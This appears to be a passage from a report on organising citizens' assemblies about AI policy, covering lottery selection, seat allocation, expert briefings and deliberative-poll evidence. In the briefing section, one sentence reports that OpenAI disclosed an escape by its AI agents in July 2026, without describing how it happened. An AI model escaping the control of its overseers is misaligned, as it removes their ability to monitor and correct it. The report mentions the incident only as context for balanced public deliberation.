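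The reason for waiting is that some choices can't be undone. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before they take any step that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. MacAskill points to moral mistakes that earlier thinkers made with great confidence. Aristotle, for example, thought deeply about ethics and still defended slavery. If his contemporaries had been able to set the rules for every later society, they might have made slavery permanent.

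Ord hopes for a final answer about the best kind of future, but the passages in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a personal blog post on the idea, show that he also plans for not finding one. If there is no moral truth to find, he would accept the view on which people would converge under ideal conditions. If they would not converge, he wants the best compromise between the remaining views, and in a note in the book he considers dividing the galaxies between them.

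Ord places this debate after humanity has reached existential security, which is still far off. His idea therefore gives little reason to convene an assembly on the purpose of civilisation this decade, but it is a reason to ask which decisions about AI would be hard to reverse and who is about to make them.

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal that fits the present better. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one version of viatopia. MacAskill illustrates the goal with a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can tell that a good education will keep her options open. He rejects designing a perfect society, because past utopias look dreadful to later generations. He also thinks solving one urgent problem after another is not enough, since superintelligence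 would bring many at once and people would need a way to rank them.

MacAskill's provisional list of what society needs includes material wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. An assembly could ask, for each item, whether people with opposite hopes for the future would all want it. Some items would be hard to agree on, because many people would rather settle certain matters for good, such as a ban on slavery, than preserve every option. The items can also conflict. He asks whether to speed up AI for cures and abundance or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and the list includes both abundance and low risk without ranking them.

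### Objections to the long reflection

Ord describes humanity as if it were a single person planning its life, but particular people would have to do the reflecting. *Reading List Preview* notes that he compares the period of reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive played no part. It also raises the concern that enthusiasts would come to see anyone who disagreed as not having reflected enough. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, goes further and accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming to be humanity's legislators without its consent.

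That accusation is too strong, because a book binds nobody and MacAskill wants billions of people to take part. But wanting them to take part does not give them a way to be heard. Ord has said in an interview that today's political debate falls far short of what the reflection would need. A series of assemblies with members chosen by lottery could at least include people other than philosophers, and new members could reopen questions that earlier members had settled.

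Enforcing the delay is a harder problem. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that irreversible change is normal, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to undo, such as the spread of cars. Preventing all such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People might also get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

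Stocker adds in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the steps may be in the wrong order, because removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, which is the kind of permanent change that people were supposed to debate first. He also expects groups to abandon the delay. If the first group to reach the stars would gain a great deal, every group has a reason to leave early, and each gains less by staying as others seem more likely to leave.

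These are good arguments against freezing the world. They have less force against Ord's more modest suggestion of the minimum binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. An end date would also ease his worry about a permanent regime, and one of MacAskill's proposals in *Better Futures* is "explicitly temporary commitments". For example, a ten-year ban on one dangerous kind of AI research would need inspectors but no world government, and it would lapse unless countries renewed it.

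The people who bear the burden of delay may never see the benefits. Stocker doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for descendants more distant from them than the pyramid builders are from people today. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that the debate itself could get worse if the economy stopped growing. People would compete for shares of a fixed income and use moral arguments to win larger ones. They would also lose practical tests, such as trade and engineering, in which bad reasoning leads to failure. The essay's evidence is thin, with Japan's centuries of near-isolation as one of its few historical examples, and it admits that the long reflection might not forbid growth at all. It prefers reflecting while growing and settling space. That avoids stagnation but gives up the main safeguard, because settlers could permanently set the rules of distant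 societies before the debate was over.

Finally, people might never agree. Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks that some good things are incompatible. Two thousand years of argument have not reconciled the classical ideal of the state with Christian morality. Ord would then fall back on a compromise between the remaining views. Dividing up the galaxies would satisfy people who only want somewhere to live by their own values, but not people who believe that creating conscious machines is wrong wherever it happens, just as a compromise on therapeutic cloning could not satisfy people who considered it killing.

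The assemblies held so far provide little evidence about convergence. The food assembly's members largely agreed on farm subsidies, which is much easier than agreeing on the purpose of civilisation. Members of the 2021 Global Assembly expressed a narrow range of opinions from the start, and agreement in such a group may only mean that it didn't include the dissenters.

### Making distant futures discussable

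Most people find it hard to say anything useful about 2060 when asked directly. Organisers can make the task easier with short written scenarios that describe life in possible futures. MacAskill's dilemma would make a good pair. In one scenario, governments let AI advance quickly, and a woman's cancer is curable, but officials can no longer explain decisions that machines make for them. In the other, governments slowed AI down, and people still understand and control their institutions, but the cure is ten years away. Participants can then discuss what they would give up to live in one future rather than the other.

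Scenario writers have even more influence than question writers, because a vivid detail can determine what participants conclude. A third scenario in which AI proves disappointing would keep participants from assuming that one of the two dramatic futures must happen. Organisers could also ask people with opposing views to edit each other's drafts.

Another method, Future Design, asks participants to act as people from the future. SOIF's *The Promise of Future Design* credits the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo in particular with developing it. The magazine Atmos traces his inspiration to Indigenous traditions of considering the next seven generations in major decisions. Kobayashi writes in *Future Design Research* that one aim is to bring people whose job is to represent future generations into today's politics.

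The early evidence came from laboratory experiments, in which groups that included a representative of future generations were able to leave resources for later groups even when this reduced their own pay. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) reviews these experiments and practical trials run with local governments.

The best-known trial took place in 2015 in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan that wanted a plan for the period up to 2060. Residents met six times over half a year. Some spoke as themselves, while others formed an "imaginary future generation" and spoke for the people who would live there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated the plan. Researchers observed that residents speaking as themselves tended to focus on the town's current state and unmet needs.

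In *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making*, Hara, Sugino and colleagues (2019) also studied participants in Yahaba, looking at how playing the role affected them. One of the paper's authors worked for the town, so it is not a fully independent evaluation. Later studies tried the method on other groups. For *Compatible effects of adopting imaginary future generations and systems thinking*, Hara, Fuchigami and colleagues (2024) held five debates in which company employees and university students described society in 2050 and the policies it would need. They combined the role-play with systems thinking, which looks at how different causes affect one another, and concluded that the combination was effective. For *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, Hara, Ikenaga and Arai (2025) worked with municipal policymakers, who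 are closer to real decisions.

The 2024 study relied on questionnaires and an analysis of what people said in the debates. These methods can detect changes in how participants talked or thought after playing the role, but finding out whether a council would later raise water charges to pay for pipes that residents' grandchildren will need requires comparing budgets years afterwards. The laboratory groups gave up real money, but only their own, and they had no voters to face. Nobody can check whether the residents of 2060 will want what their stand-ins asked for, either.

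Future Design has another weakness when the subject is AI. Someone who speaks as a resident of 2060 assumes that people still exist then, so the role leaves out the extinction that worries many of the people calling for a global conversation. It also makes today's risks look smaller, because in the imagined future everyone has survived them. Organisers could correct for this by giving each future group a different scenario, including one in which people lost control of AI and only a few survived.

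## Choosing the participants

Belgium's 2024 panel on AI and the 2021 Global Assembly on climate both chose their members by lottery. The Belgian organisers could start from a list of addresses, but no such list exists for the whole world, so the Global Assembly started from a map.

### Defining the population and inviting people

Organisers must first decide whom the group should resemble. The Belgian organisers accepted people aged 16 and over but excluded holders of political office, party employees, serving diplomats and anyone involved in running the panel. They also reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, partly because under-16s have no political voice. This choice is defensible, but it meant the panel did not mirror the Belgian population.

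A research company then drew 16,200 people from a commercial database of three million residents, roughly a quarter of the country. It divided the invitation letters among the provinces by population and addressed half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who are less likely to accept. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union reports 1,170 positive replies, or 7.2%. FPS Foreign Affairs gives 1,070, which doesn't match that percentage. About one letter in 270 led to a seat. People could reply by post, by phone or online, and members received €320, free childcare and, if they lived far away, a hotel room.

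The quality of the lists used to choose participants varies by country. The Nordic countries keep central population registers, but American organisers rely on postal lists that under-represent rural areas and Hispanic households (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). In Germany each municipality holds its own register. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters through at most 80 municipalities and still give every resident an equal chance of receiving one. An equal split would mean 250 letters per municipality, but many municipalities won't release the names of more than about a tenth of their residents, so a village of 500 could supply only 50. The solution is to send such villages fewer letters but give them a higher chance of being chosen.

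For the Global Assembly, a computer picked 100 points on the map, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. The organisers recruited a local organisation near each point as community host, and the host looked for candidates within 200 km. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that hosts mostly approached people in the street or at their doors, so that nobody needed a phone or a formal address to be chosen. The organisers recommended four to six candidates per point, and the hosts found 675 altogether. A second lottery picked one member for each point.

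Recruitment was messier in practice. Curato and colleagues found that lockdowns prevented door-knocking in many places, and that hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. One host in a Latin American city considered street recruitment too dangerous. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, but some hosts put forward friends or relatives of acquaintances.

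The payment may have encouraged this. Each member received $700, according to Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, and 70 of the 100 members earned $10 a day or less, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*. For them a seat was worth at least 70 days' income, which is a good reason to recommend a relative. Curato and colleagues also point out that in a small village everyone knows the host anyway. Having a second organisation draw households by lot would be fairer than relying on the host's contacts.

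### Drawing the members

People who volunteer differ from those who don't, so organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Quotas make the panel look more like the population but give volunteers unequal chances. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 30 places. Two-thirds of them have degrees, compared with one-third of the population, so the quotas reserve 10 places for graduates and 20 for everyone else. Each of the 200 graduates has a 5% chance of a place, and each of the 100 others has a 20% chance.

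Quotas make some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection unavoidable, but older selection programs created far more than the quotas required. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) compared one such program with their own, LEXIMIN, on ten real lotteries. In the largest, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so their average chance was 6.4%. The older program, which filled the seats one at a time, gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%. LEXIMIN gave everyone a chance of at least 2.6%.

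LEXIMIN builds a collection of complete panels that all meet the quotas. It gives each panel a probability so that the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer is as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. It keeps adding panels until no new one would make the chances fairer. Finally, it draws one panel using these probabilities.

Because LEXIMIN raises low selection chances without limiting high ones, a volunteer can sometimes guarantee a seat by lying about personal traits, as Baharav and Flanigan explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). LEXIMIN also draws from only a few of the possible panels. In *Maximally Random Sortition* (April 2026), de Azevedo and Gölz proposed giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets every quota,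 but their program is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries.

They also tested how well panels represent groups without a quota by removing one quota, such as age, and checking how often the panels still met it by chance. In many cases LEXIMIN's panels could never do so, while the new method performed better. But the new method makes individual chances less equal. Across 47 lotteries, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A hybrid method aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances but spreads them over as many panels as possible. For AI, the hybrid is probably the best choice when it can finish the calculation, because organisers can't set a quota for everything that shapes people's views of AI. It finished for 48 of the 86 lotteries.

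No selection algorithm can guarantee that every combination of traits is adequately represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women.

### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the lottery and the first session, and some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. Organisers had often worked hardest to recruit members of these groups.

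Organisers commonly choose a duplicate panel as a reserve, or add extra members from groups they expect to have more dropouts. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were accurate, a reserve half the size of the panel did as well as waiting to see who dropped out and then choosing replacements from all the remaining volunteers.

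Real estimates of dropout rates were less accurate. When Assos and colleagues tested the methods on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, no method was always best, and in two of them a version that assumed equal dropout rates did better than the full method. A new assembly on AI would have no dropout records, so it should probably start with the equal-rates version. The method also picks alternates without a lottery, which may favour groups that are less likely to drop out. In a world assembly, replacements should usually speak the same language as the person they replace, so the unused candidates from the same point are the obvious reserve.

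### How far 100 people can represent the world

Suppose organisers draw 100 people at random from the whole world. Each draw has a 99.5% chance of missing a country with 0.5% of the world's population, or about 40 million people, so the chance that the country has no member is 0.995^100, or about 61%. With 1,000 members, the chance would be under 1%.

The 2021 lottery shows how unevenly a draw can represent countries. Mexico, Japan and Vietnam each have more than 1% of the world's people but got no member, while Singapore, with 0.07%, got one. Of the 49 countries and territories drawn, 38 had a single member.

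Estimates of public opinion are uncertain too. For a simple random sample of 100 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. For 1,000 people, it is about 3 points. If 55 of 100 members voted to slow AI down, the share of the public who agree could plausibly be between 45% and 65%.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that everyone drawn takes part. Most people refuse, and a larger sample does not correct for that. Members also influence one another, so one persuasive speaker could move many votes. Running ten separate groups of 100 with the same materials would show how much the outcome depends on who is in each group. Earlier pilots cost $10,000 per member, so at that rate the ten groups would cost about $10 million.

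The Global Assembly called its 100 members "a snapshot of the planet's population". This fairly describes their backgrounds. For example, 32 had never attended school or had left before the age of 12, almost exactly the world's proportion. But a narrow vote among them would not justify announcing that "humanity wants" something. The organisers of an assembly on AI could reasonably say that people from very different backgrounds heard the evidence and mostly agreed. A majority of 85% would support that claim much better than one of 55%.

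### Dividing the seats

| Rule | Effect on an assembly of 100 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| By population | China and India had 18 seats each in 2021, and the United States had 5 | Small countries usually have no member |
| Equally by region | With six regions, Oceania and Asia would each have about 17 | One person in Oceania would count as much as about 100 in Asia |
| By exposure to AI's effects | More seats for places where AI threatens jobs or companies build data centres | Somebody must decide which effects count |

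The right rule for allocating seats depends partly on the question. If members are discussing whether people might lose control of AI, everyone is exposed, so allocating seats by population reflects exposure. If the subject is jobs, call-centre workers in Manila have more at stake than most people. The food and climate assembly could give extra places to regions threatened by climate change because indexes of climate risk already exist. There is no equally accepted index of exposure to AI, and whoever designed one would be deciding who gets the seats.

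Seats should therefore be allocated by population, with perhaps a minimum of two for each region so that the Pacific is not left out again. People especially affected by AI could give evidence, which would bring their experience into the discussion without changing the balance of votes.

It is harder to decide how many seats to give countries that build frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The better solution is to keep the seats proportional and hold separate national panels in the United States and China, with their results published alongside the assembly's. Five Americans out of 100 may seem too few when most of the leading companies are American, and the US government might take more notice of an assembly with 20, but Americans already elect a government with power over those companies. If China refused to let its citizens take part, nearly a fifth of the seats would be empty. The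 organisers should leave them empty and say so, because giving them to other countries would hide China's absence.

About a quarter of the world's people are offline, so about a quarter of the members should be too. To achieve this, organisers would need to set a quota for people who are offline, recruit them in person or by post, and help them get online if the sessions are virtual.

Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity. The Belgian panel let members under 18 bring a parent, which would work for teenagers elsewhere. Younger children could meet in their own panel and send its report to the main assembly. A lottery cannot select people who have not been born, but members can speak on their behalf, as in the Japanese role-plays. Members who do this should not get an extra vote.

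### Attitudes to AI, and people who decline

A group can match the population in age, sex and education and still consist mostly of AI enthusiasts. The Global Assembly tried to prevent a similar imbalance with quotas for opinion on climate change. Hosts had to find four candidates who thought it was an emergency and two who did not, and some struggled to find the latter. In the final group, 60 members considered climate change a global crisis, 32 did not and 8 didn't know, close to the shares in a UN survey. The discussions still covered a fairly narrow range of opinion, so selecting people on one question about attitudes was evidently not enough.

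An assembly on AI could ask volunteers how worried they are and, separately, whether companies should speed up, slow down or stop AI development. It would need a survey in each country to set the quotas, including a quota for people who answer "don't know", who may be numerous. Volunteers should answer before they learn the quotas. Organisers can check someone's age but not whether a supporter of a ban is pretending to be undecided, so LEXIMIN's vulnerability to lying is more serious here. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, their method resists such manipulation as well as any method can.

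The evidence on who declines is mostly about broad groups. Flanigan and colleagues give graduates as an example of people more likely to accept. The Belgian organisers expected fewer volunteers from poorer groups, and the Swiss organisers suspected that people who felt they knew little about AI stayed away. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, says quotas only "supposedly" make up for an unrepresentative pool of volunteers.

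This scepticism is justified. Suppose 30% of the public is enthusiastic about AI and enthusiasts are twice as likely as everyone else to volunteer. They will then make up 46% of the volunteers (0.6 / 1.3). If enthusiasm is equally common among men and women, young and old, demographic quotas will not reduce that figure. Organisers could telephone a few hundred people who ignored the invitation and ask them only the two questions about attitudes. Some would refuse again, but a large difference between the answers of those who responded and those of the volunteers would be a clear warning that the volunteers were unrepresentative.

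### Signs of a bad sample

The easiest way to check the selection is to compare the targets with the group that took part. The Belgian panel missed its education targets by modest amounts. 47% of members had been through higher education, against a target of 41%, and two of the 60 had no more than primary schooling, when the target implied about four. The panel's table also gives the share of French speakers as 32%, although 25 of the 60 members is 42%, so it is useful to ask for the numbers of people as well as the percentages.

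Organisers can also compare members' opinions before the first session with those of the wider public. The EPFL AI Center's survey before the Swiss assembly allows this comparison, despite its low response rate. If 60% of the public but only 30% of new members want AI to slow down, the lottery has probably missed people, even if the group matches the public on age and sex. Traits without quotas, such as how often members use a chatbot, are especially useful to compare because the organisers did not adjust the group to match the public on them.

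Organisers should repeat the comparison using the members who remain for the final vote. The Belgian panel lost only three people. If an assembly loses 15, and 10 of them had left school early, its mix of education levels will no longer match the one the lottery produced.

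## Informing participants and discussing across ideological divides

If the lottery selects a representative group, its members will disagree about AI before the first session, and some will distrust any expert the organisers invite. Organisers can identify these divisions beforehand and plan the briefing and sessions around them.

### How people divide over AI

Americans' views on AI divide only loosely by party, though more than they did in 2025. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021, by 45% to 31%, but the parties were level in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). By June 2026, Democrats were more worried, by 56% to 49% (Pew Research Center, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*, 2026). Most of the change came from the two ends of the political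 spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates hardly moved.

Attitudes to the government of the day probably explain part of this, because President Trump opposes slowing AI down. In 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively (Tech Brew, 2025). About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) thinks Republican control of Washington explains a similar gap in another survey. An election could reverse the pattern, so organisers should measure opinion shortly before they recruit.

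Two polls from autumn 2026 asked about specific worries about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the other, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
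|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 75% | 68% | Pew Research Center |

Republicans and Democrats differ much more over inequality than over job losses. But about 8 in 10 American adults, including most members of both parties, think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans are more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats the environment. An American panel might quickly agree that people must stay in control, then split over whether slowing AI development would let China get ahead.

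Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll found few Americans think either party has an advantage on the issue, while a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge.

There is less evidence about political divisions elsewhere. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Europeans' support for legal rules depended largely on whether they thought current EU regulation was adequate, rather than directly on ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared several countries, including Brazil, Germany and India. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, it found almost the same average support for regulation in the United States and China, despite the rivalry between their governments. Chinese respondents were, however, more likely to give high scores.

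The public is less clearly divided than specialists, who often argue over whether present harms or catastrophic risks deserve more attention. In the European study, people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable also tended to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. People may still rank the dangers differently. In the ABC poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. An agenda that covered only one of these risks would lose some members' interest.

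None of these polls measures beliefs about what makes humans unique. A member who believes that only people have souls may object to an AI carer however safe it is. Another may think that a mind is a process a computer could also run, and worry about how people will treat such machines. Accident statistics won't settle that disagreement, but people can support the same rule for different reasons, as the scientists and faith leaders who signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence did. Briefings should avoid terms for AI that favour one side, such as "a new kind of mind" or "just a calculator".

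### Briefing members when experts disagree

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* says deliberation needs accurate information, a range of arguments and enough time. Experts disagree about whether some of the information on AI is accurate.

South Korea's nuclear panel is a good model because each side wrote its own chapter of the sourcebook. The AI debate has more than two sides, so a committee for choosing witnesses could include someone who wants to build faster, someone who wants a ban, someone who considers superintelligence a distraction and someone from a country that mainly wants access to AI. Each could name one witness, and together they could choose the others. Participants should also be able to ask for a witness the committee didn't think of.

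The organisers should publish the list of speakers before the first session and explain any later changes. When the Belgian organisers changed speakers partway through, outsiders could not tell whether this corrected a bias or introduced one.

A balanced discussion need not give every claim equal time. OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' escape in July 2026, so a witness who denied it would only mislead people. But there is a real dispute about whether the incident makes a worse one likely, and members should hear both answers.

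Forecasts need care when experts disagree as widely as Soares describes. Suppose five witnesses put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 10% and five put it at 95%. The average is 52.5%, which none of them believes. It would be better to show all ten numbers on one line and ask a witness from each end what they assume and what evidence would change their mind. The briefing should also specify what each person is predicting, by what date, and whether the forecast assumes that governments do nothing. A witness who owns shares in an AI company or works for a campaign should say so.

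Two official reports could supply a shared set of facts. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025, reviews research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. It is a reasonable starting point, but it concentrates on risks, so members would need another source on benefits. Developers' supporters will also point out that Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The UN panel's report, so far only preliminary, has broader political backing, but some Americans may dismiss it because the United States voted against the panel's members.

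Neither report should go to participants unedited. The committee could write a booklet of about 20 pages based on both, add evidence on benefits and recent events, and mark any sentence that a committee member disputes. Participants would then learn which claims are contested without reading hundreds of pages.

### A session from start to finish

A booklet on its own is unlikely to change much. When organisers of earlier deliberative polls tested information separately, people who received only the information showed little or no change of opinion, according to Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. Their own project, America in One Room, combined information with discussion over a long weekend. Adapted to the question of when, if ever, a company should be allowed to build superintelligence, its format would work like this:

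1. Members answer a questionnaire at home before they see any materials. A control group, which will not attend, answers the same questions.
2. Members read the booklet and watch short videos with the best arguments for and against each option.
3. They meet for 90 minutes in groups of about 13, which the organisers have formed at random. A trained moderator makes sure the group considers each side's arguments and keeps her own views to herself.
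4. Each group agrees on questions for the experts. One might ask how testers would know that people could still shut a system down.
5. All the groups come together for another 90 minutes, and experts with opposing views answer the questions. Groups can also send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers.
6. The same small groups move on to the next subject, so that members get to know one another.
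7. Before leaving, everyone answers the first questionnaire again in private. Nobody has to vote by a show of hands.

The last step means that a member who changed her mind on the final afternoon does not have to tell the group. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that such polls are only interactive surveys, in which citizens cannot write proposals together. The criticism is fair, because poll members can only rate options that the organisers thought of. Members of an assembly can come up with new options, but they may feel pressure to go along with the group when drafting text together. Organisers can get most of both advantages by letting small groups write the proposals and then holding a secret ballot on each.

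### America in One Room

The project brought 526 registered voters to Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end. NORC recruited them and a control group of 844. The participants in Dallas discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of one party had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other had chosen the opposite end, and the majorities of those with an opinion in each party were on opposite sides. After the weekend, the parties' average positions on 20 of the 26 had moved significantly closer together, or to the same side, compared with changes in the control group.

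| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
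| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

In all five cases, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap between them narrowed when the party that started further from the position they were moving towards shifted more. On refugees, Democrats became more firmly opposed to cuts, while Republican support for cuts fell from 65% to 34%. On the savings bonds, Democrats moved more, with their support falling from 62% to 21%. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly, but not significantly.

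People who began at 0 or 10 became less extreme on all 26 proposals. Some of that change was bound to happen, since someone at 10 can only stay there or move down, but the changes were still significant compared with the control group.

Members also came to like each other more. On a "feeling thermometer", where a higher number means warmer feelings, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed. Members with the most extreme opinions warmed the most, although the Republican group with the largest gain had only ten people.

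These results are impressive for one weekend, but they have limits as a guide for an organiser working on AI. Fishkin directs the Stanford laboratory that runs deliberative polls, so he is evaluating his own method. Opinion also moved left overall and in four of the five subject areas, so a sceptical Republican could reasonably ask whether the materials were as balanced as the organisers intended. The large shift to the right on the economy makes a simple left-wing bias less likely.

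The third limit, which matters more, is that the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarised. AI currently looks more like these proposals. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but the parties don't have clear majorities on opposite sides. Organisers should therefore not expect an AI panel to produce the large shifts that the Dallas participants made on immigration. Rose mentions recent American panels on AI in Snohomish and Utah but gives no before-and-after comparison of the parties, which would be the most direct evidence.

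### How long the effects last

Most of the change in policy views faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants averaged 4.14 before the weekend, 3.87 just after it and 4.05 ten months later. By then the difference from the control group had largely disappeared, and the warmer feelings had mostly faded too.

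The effects on political engagement lasted longer. Ten months later, participants followed the election campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. A year after the event, 59.5% of participants planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group.

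Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but the groups already differed at the start. The participants were more liberal on average, and fewer had stopped their education at high school or earlier. The share of Republicans was also about 5 points lower among them, and the share of Democrats 3 points higher. If everyone voted for their own party, that alone would produce 8 of the 24 points of difference. Among people in the middle of the policy scale, support for Biden was still higher than predicted by a statistical model that allowed for such differences, so the weekend may well have had some effect on voting, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

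A later America in One Room event met online in June 2023 to discuss elections and voting rules, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*. Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that dissatisfaction with American democracy fell by 18 points to 54%, and by 31 points among Republicans. Support for restoring voting rights to people leaving prison rose from 50% to 65% during the discussions. When the organisers questioned participants again three months later, it had slipped to 58%, so about half the gain remained (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *America in One Room*). Among Republicans, support rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%.

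This looks more durable than the 2019 result, but the follow-up came after three months rather than ten. The organisers' summary also covers only the changes that lasted, so it doesn't show how many others disappeared.

Fading matters less if the purpose is to advise a government. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a recommendation should reflect what people think while the arguments are fresh, much as nobody asks a jury to confirm its verdict a year later. This argument is convincing when a decision is due within weeks. But if a commissioner takes two years to respond, members may no longer hold the views in their report, and organisers should ask them again.

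### When talking makes divisions worse

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme the "law of group polarization". If six people who are mildly worried about AI meet for an evening, and each has a different reason, everyone hears five new reasons to worry and hardly any not to. They may also want to fit in, so someone who learns that her friends are more worried than she is may move towards their view. Six enthusiasts would become more enthusiastic in the same way. Bringing together people with different views does not always prevent polarization. Fishkin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Wojcieszak in which people with extreme views became even more extreme.

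Other experiments show that the topic of a conversation matters. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports two experiments that paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In the first, 478 people talked about their perfect day, and only some were told that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew came to dislike the other party much less, enough to reverse about two decades of growing hostility, but the effect had faded three months later. In the second, some pairs had to discuss what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other, and this had almost no effect on hostility.

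In America in One Room, by contrast, people argued about politics all weekend and liked one another more afterwards. This may be because the Dallas groups discussed particular policies, whereas the pairs discussed the parties themselves. The Dallas groups also spent days together, with a moderator, balanced materials and a joint task. Research suggests that contact between hostile groups works best when both sides have equal status, work together towards a common goal and have the support of an institution. Agreeing on a question for an expert gives people a common goal even when they want opposite answers.

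Similar methods have had some success in deeply divided societies. After a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. Polls in Bulgaria and Australia studied attitudes to the treatment of Roma and Aboriginal people respectively. Organised discussions between Israelis and Palestinians also suggest that contact can help. Fishkin and colleagues report these cases only briefly, and none concerned a technology.

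The better results came from groups that mixed people with different views and gave them balanced arguments, a shared task, enough time and a private final ballot. America in One Room combined all of these, so it can't show which one produced its results. Organisers should be cautious about leaving any of them out.

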